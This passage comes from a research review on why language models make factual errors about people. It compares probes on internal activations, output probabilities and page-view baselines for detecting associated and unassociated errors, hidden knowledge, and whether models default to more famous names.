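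The split of 1,406 to 7,381 depends on the threshold, and the researchers tried only one. They set it at the average for correct answers, which is demanding. Many correct answers probably fall below that average, so an error could depend on the name as much as those answers do and still count as unassociated. With a lower threshold, more errors would count as associated.

Some of the contrast between the groups also follows from how they are defined. Unassociated errors are those in which the name matters less, so we would expect activations that reflect the use of the name to differ for them.

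Cheang and colleagues checked the split with two interventions they had not used for sorting. They corrupted the activations at the name and, separately, at the last token of the prompt. Both interventions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. The first check is not fully independent of the sorting, because information at the name reaches the answer mainly through the attention they had blocked in that step.

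A model can also use a name without having learned anything about the person. It might guess that Brenda Johnston's father was called Johnston, and blocking her name would then change the answer. But such guesses can explain few associated errors, because these errors were very rare among the least popular people, where guesses should be most common.

Associated and unassociated errors also differed in their activations at the last token, which the researchers compared by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). In early layers, the similarity between different answers' activations was about 0.9 in every group. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each person's name had added different information. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, because their activations mostly reflected shared wording.

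### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues next trained detectors to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
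| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as activations did. A detector can therefore score well on these errors just by identifying obscure people. Neither page views nor the answer's probability helped detect associated errors, because the model gave these errors about the same probability as correct answers, and the people involved were about as well known as those it answered correctly about.

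Activations still carry some information about associated errors. The AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance but too low for practical use. At a cut-off of 0.5, the best detector caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 7.5%. A larger training set or a better probe might narrow the gap, so these results do not show that the information is missing from the activations.

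Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree had the same weakness. With five answers per question, AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. A model that relies on a strong but misleading association will often repeat the same mistake.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained one version on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, it declined in 82% of the cases where the original model had made an unassociated error. It also declined in 28% of the cases where the original had made an associated error and 29.5% of those where it had answered correctly, so it was no more cautious about associated errors than about correct answers. Another version, trained on associated errors, declined in only 33% of the cases where the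 original had made that kind of error.

### Errors about popular and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly page views. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer in the groups with the fewest and most views.

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Highest | 52 | 14 | 34 |

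LLaMA made far fewer errors about the most popular people than about the least popular, but a larger share of them were associated errors. The share was 29% (14 of 48) for the most popular people and about 1% (1 of 95) for the least popular.

Most errors about popular people were still unassociated, so only a minority are hard to detect inside the model. That minority matters more than its share suggests because people probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones. The share may also differ in stronger models. Calderon and colleagues found that the largest models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on, so missing knowledge should cause fewer errors in those models. Researchers have not yet measured how many of the remaining errors are associated.

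A detector can look accurate overall and still miss associated errors. In the LLaMA results, associated errors made up 16% of all errors. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the other errors, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89.

### Reading the activations at the answer itself

Other researchers emphasise how much a model's activations reveal about its errors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that earlier probes had often read the activations in the wrong place. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct, but researchers had usually read the activations at the end of the answer or the end of the question.

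On trivia questions, reading activations at the deciding word instead of the last token of the answer raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.71 to 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral-7B, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The best measure based on the model's output was the lowest raw score it gave to any token of the exact answer, which reached an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Activations therefore detected errors better than the model's visible confidence did, though not by much for Llama.

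These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, because Orgad and colleagues counted all errors together, so a probe could do well by detecting mostly unassociated ones. Their probes also transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, the probes did no better than scores based on the model's output, and sometimes did worse.

Orgad and colleagues also report cases in which the right answer could be identified from a model's activations even though the model consistently gave a wrong one.

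### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this idea measurable. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the right answer did not come up, they added it. For each question, they define a model's knowledge as

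K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The value of K depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or the probability of "True" when researchers ask the model whether an answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

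In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores for six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
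| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Ranking answers by the probability of generating them gets three pairs right (K = 0.375), ranking by the probability of "True" gets five (K = 0.625), and ranking by the probe's score gets all eight (K = 1). The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, a mistake that seems to come from an association, yet its activations held enough information for the probe to rank both right answers above it.

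Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The increase was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, it was 12.5%. The probe could not have learned the answers in training, because no subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions.

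For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues used different prompts and found a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it.

Hidden knowledge is harder to use. When a model took the most likely next token each time, it answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting the model to produce the right answer at all.

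### Ranking answers and detecting errors

A probe can rank the answers to one question perfectly and still be a poor error detector. In the Volvo example, the probe scored "Volvo" at only 0.080, still above all four wrong answers. A detector that rejected every answer below 0.5 would have rejected all six, including both right ones.

Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers about different people. The second task is harder because the detector's scores must be comparable across questions, but it is also easier because the detector can use the difficulty of the question or the obscurity of the person.

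*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares both tasks in models that run the same layers several times. It tests whether activations early in a model's reasoning can predict if the final answer will be right. After accounting for question difficulty, activations added little to predictions across different questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This fits both sets of results, although a direct test would check whether a probe ranks the right answer above an associated error about the same famous person.

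### Whether activations add to cheaper signals

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so a useful probe should beat signals that are easier to obtain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline than a single confidence score by combining the question, the answer's text and length, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a score based on activations and measured the change in AUROC for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

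On a task where models had to recall the identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, activations added at most about 0.004 to the AUROC. The identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one model, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, activations added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, but Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the comparison also included the full text of its response.

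The recall task is weak evidence about errors involving people, because Li and colleagues counted an identifier as wrong only if it did not exist. A real identifier for the wrong weakness would pass. Their multiple-choice results are more relevant and suggest that activations contain some information that the output lacks.

How much information a model's activations contain about whether its answer will be right varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes, which read the activations just before the model began to answer, with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording and subject. On a new set of 784 questions, activations improved predictions of Qwen3-1.7B's correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the margin of error. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved predictions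 by 21 to 25 points on two existing sets of trivia, PopQA and TriviaQA.

Model size does not seem to explain the difference, because results for a larger Qwen model were within 2 points of those for the smaller one. Kazei points out that Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently but wrongly. This training may have strengthened the signal, but the study did not test that possibility.

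Another easily obtained signal is how a different model handles the same question. Xiao and co-authors reported in 2025 that a predictor trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes of the model itself. Seo and co-authors traced much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, the model's own activations had no clear advantage. The researchers thought that agreement between models might be hiding a real one. Any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so evidence that one would answer correctly usually applied to the other too.

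They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own activations were better than the other model's by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and question set. They had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that each model recalls a different set of facts, whereas any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

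This is evidence that a model's activations contain some information about its own recall that another model cannot supply. But the advantage is small, and the probes read activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered. Ashuach and colleagues therefore measured whether a model was likely to answer correctly, which is different from detecting that the answer "Chicago" is false.

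### Whether models default to the more famous person

If association causes errors about famous people, a model might choose the more famous of two names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names and a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the physicist described "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi, but a model may answer Einstein, despite the "not", because his name is strongly associated with relativity.

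The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors and the highest rate was 3.4%.

Missing knowledge does not explain all the errors. The researchers also asked Claude separately about the fact that ruled one scientist out and about whether the other scientist fitted it. With less reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

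To measure fame, Hu and colleagues combined the page views, length and number of external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions. Every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest, whereas a model that defaulted to fame would have made more. The table shows error rates for three of the eight settings.

| Model | Wrong scientist more famous | Wrong scientist not more famous |
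|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

A likely reason is that the deciding fact is about the scientist it rules out. Fame makes that scientist's name more familiar, but it also makes the model more likely to recall the fact and eliminate them. In the test, models only choose between two given names, so they might still favour famous names when they have to produce an answer themselves.

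Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between a person and a particular attribute, such as a prize, a university or a field. They support this with a theorem showing that the wrong answer becomes more probable if the misleading link is sufficiently more common in training than the correct one. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two links, so only their frequency matters. The researchers also could not count either link, because the models' training text is unpublished. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence for this explanation, though they are good evidence against a simple preference for fame.

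These errors were also hard to detect from inside a model. On answers from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, three detectors based on activations had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66, and three based on the model's uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58. A program that compared each answer with the full profiles of both scientists reached 0.99. The program had information that the other detectors lacked, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better designed. But for a user who needs to check an answer about a famous person, a reliable source is far more useful than the model's activations.
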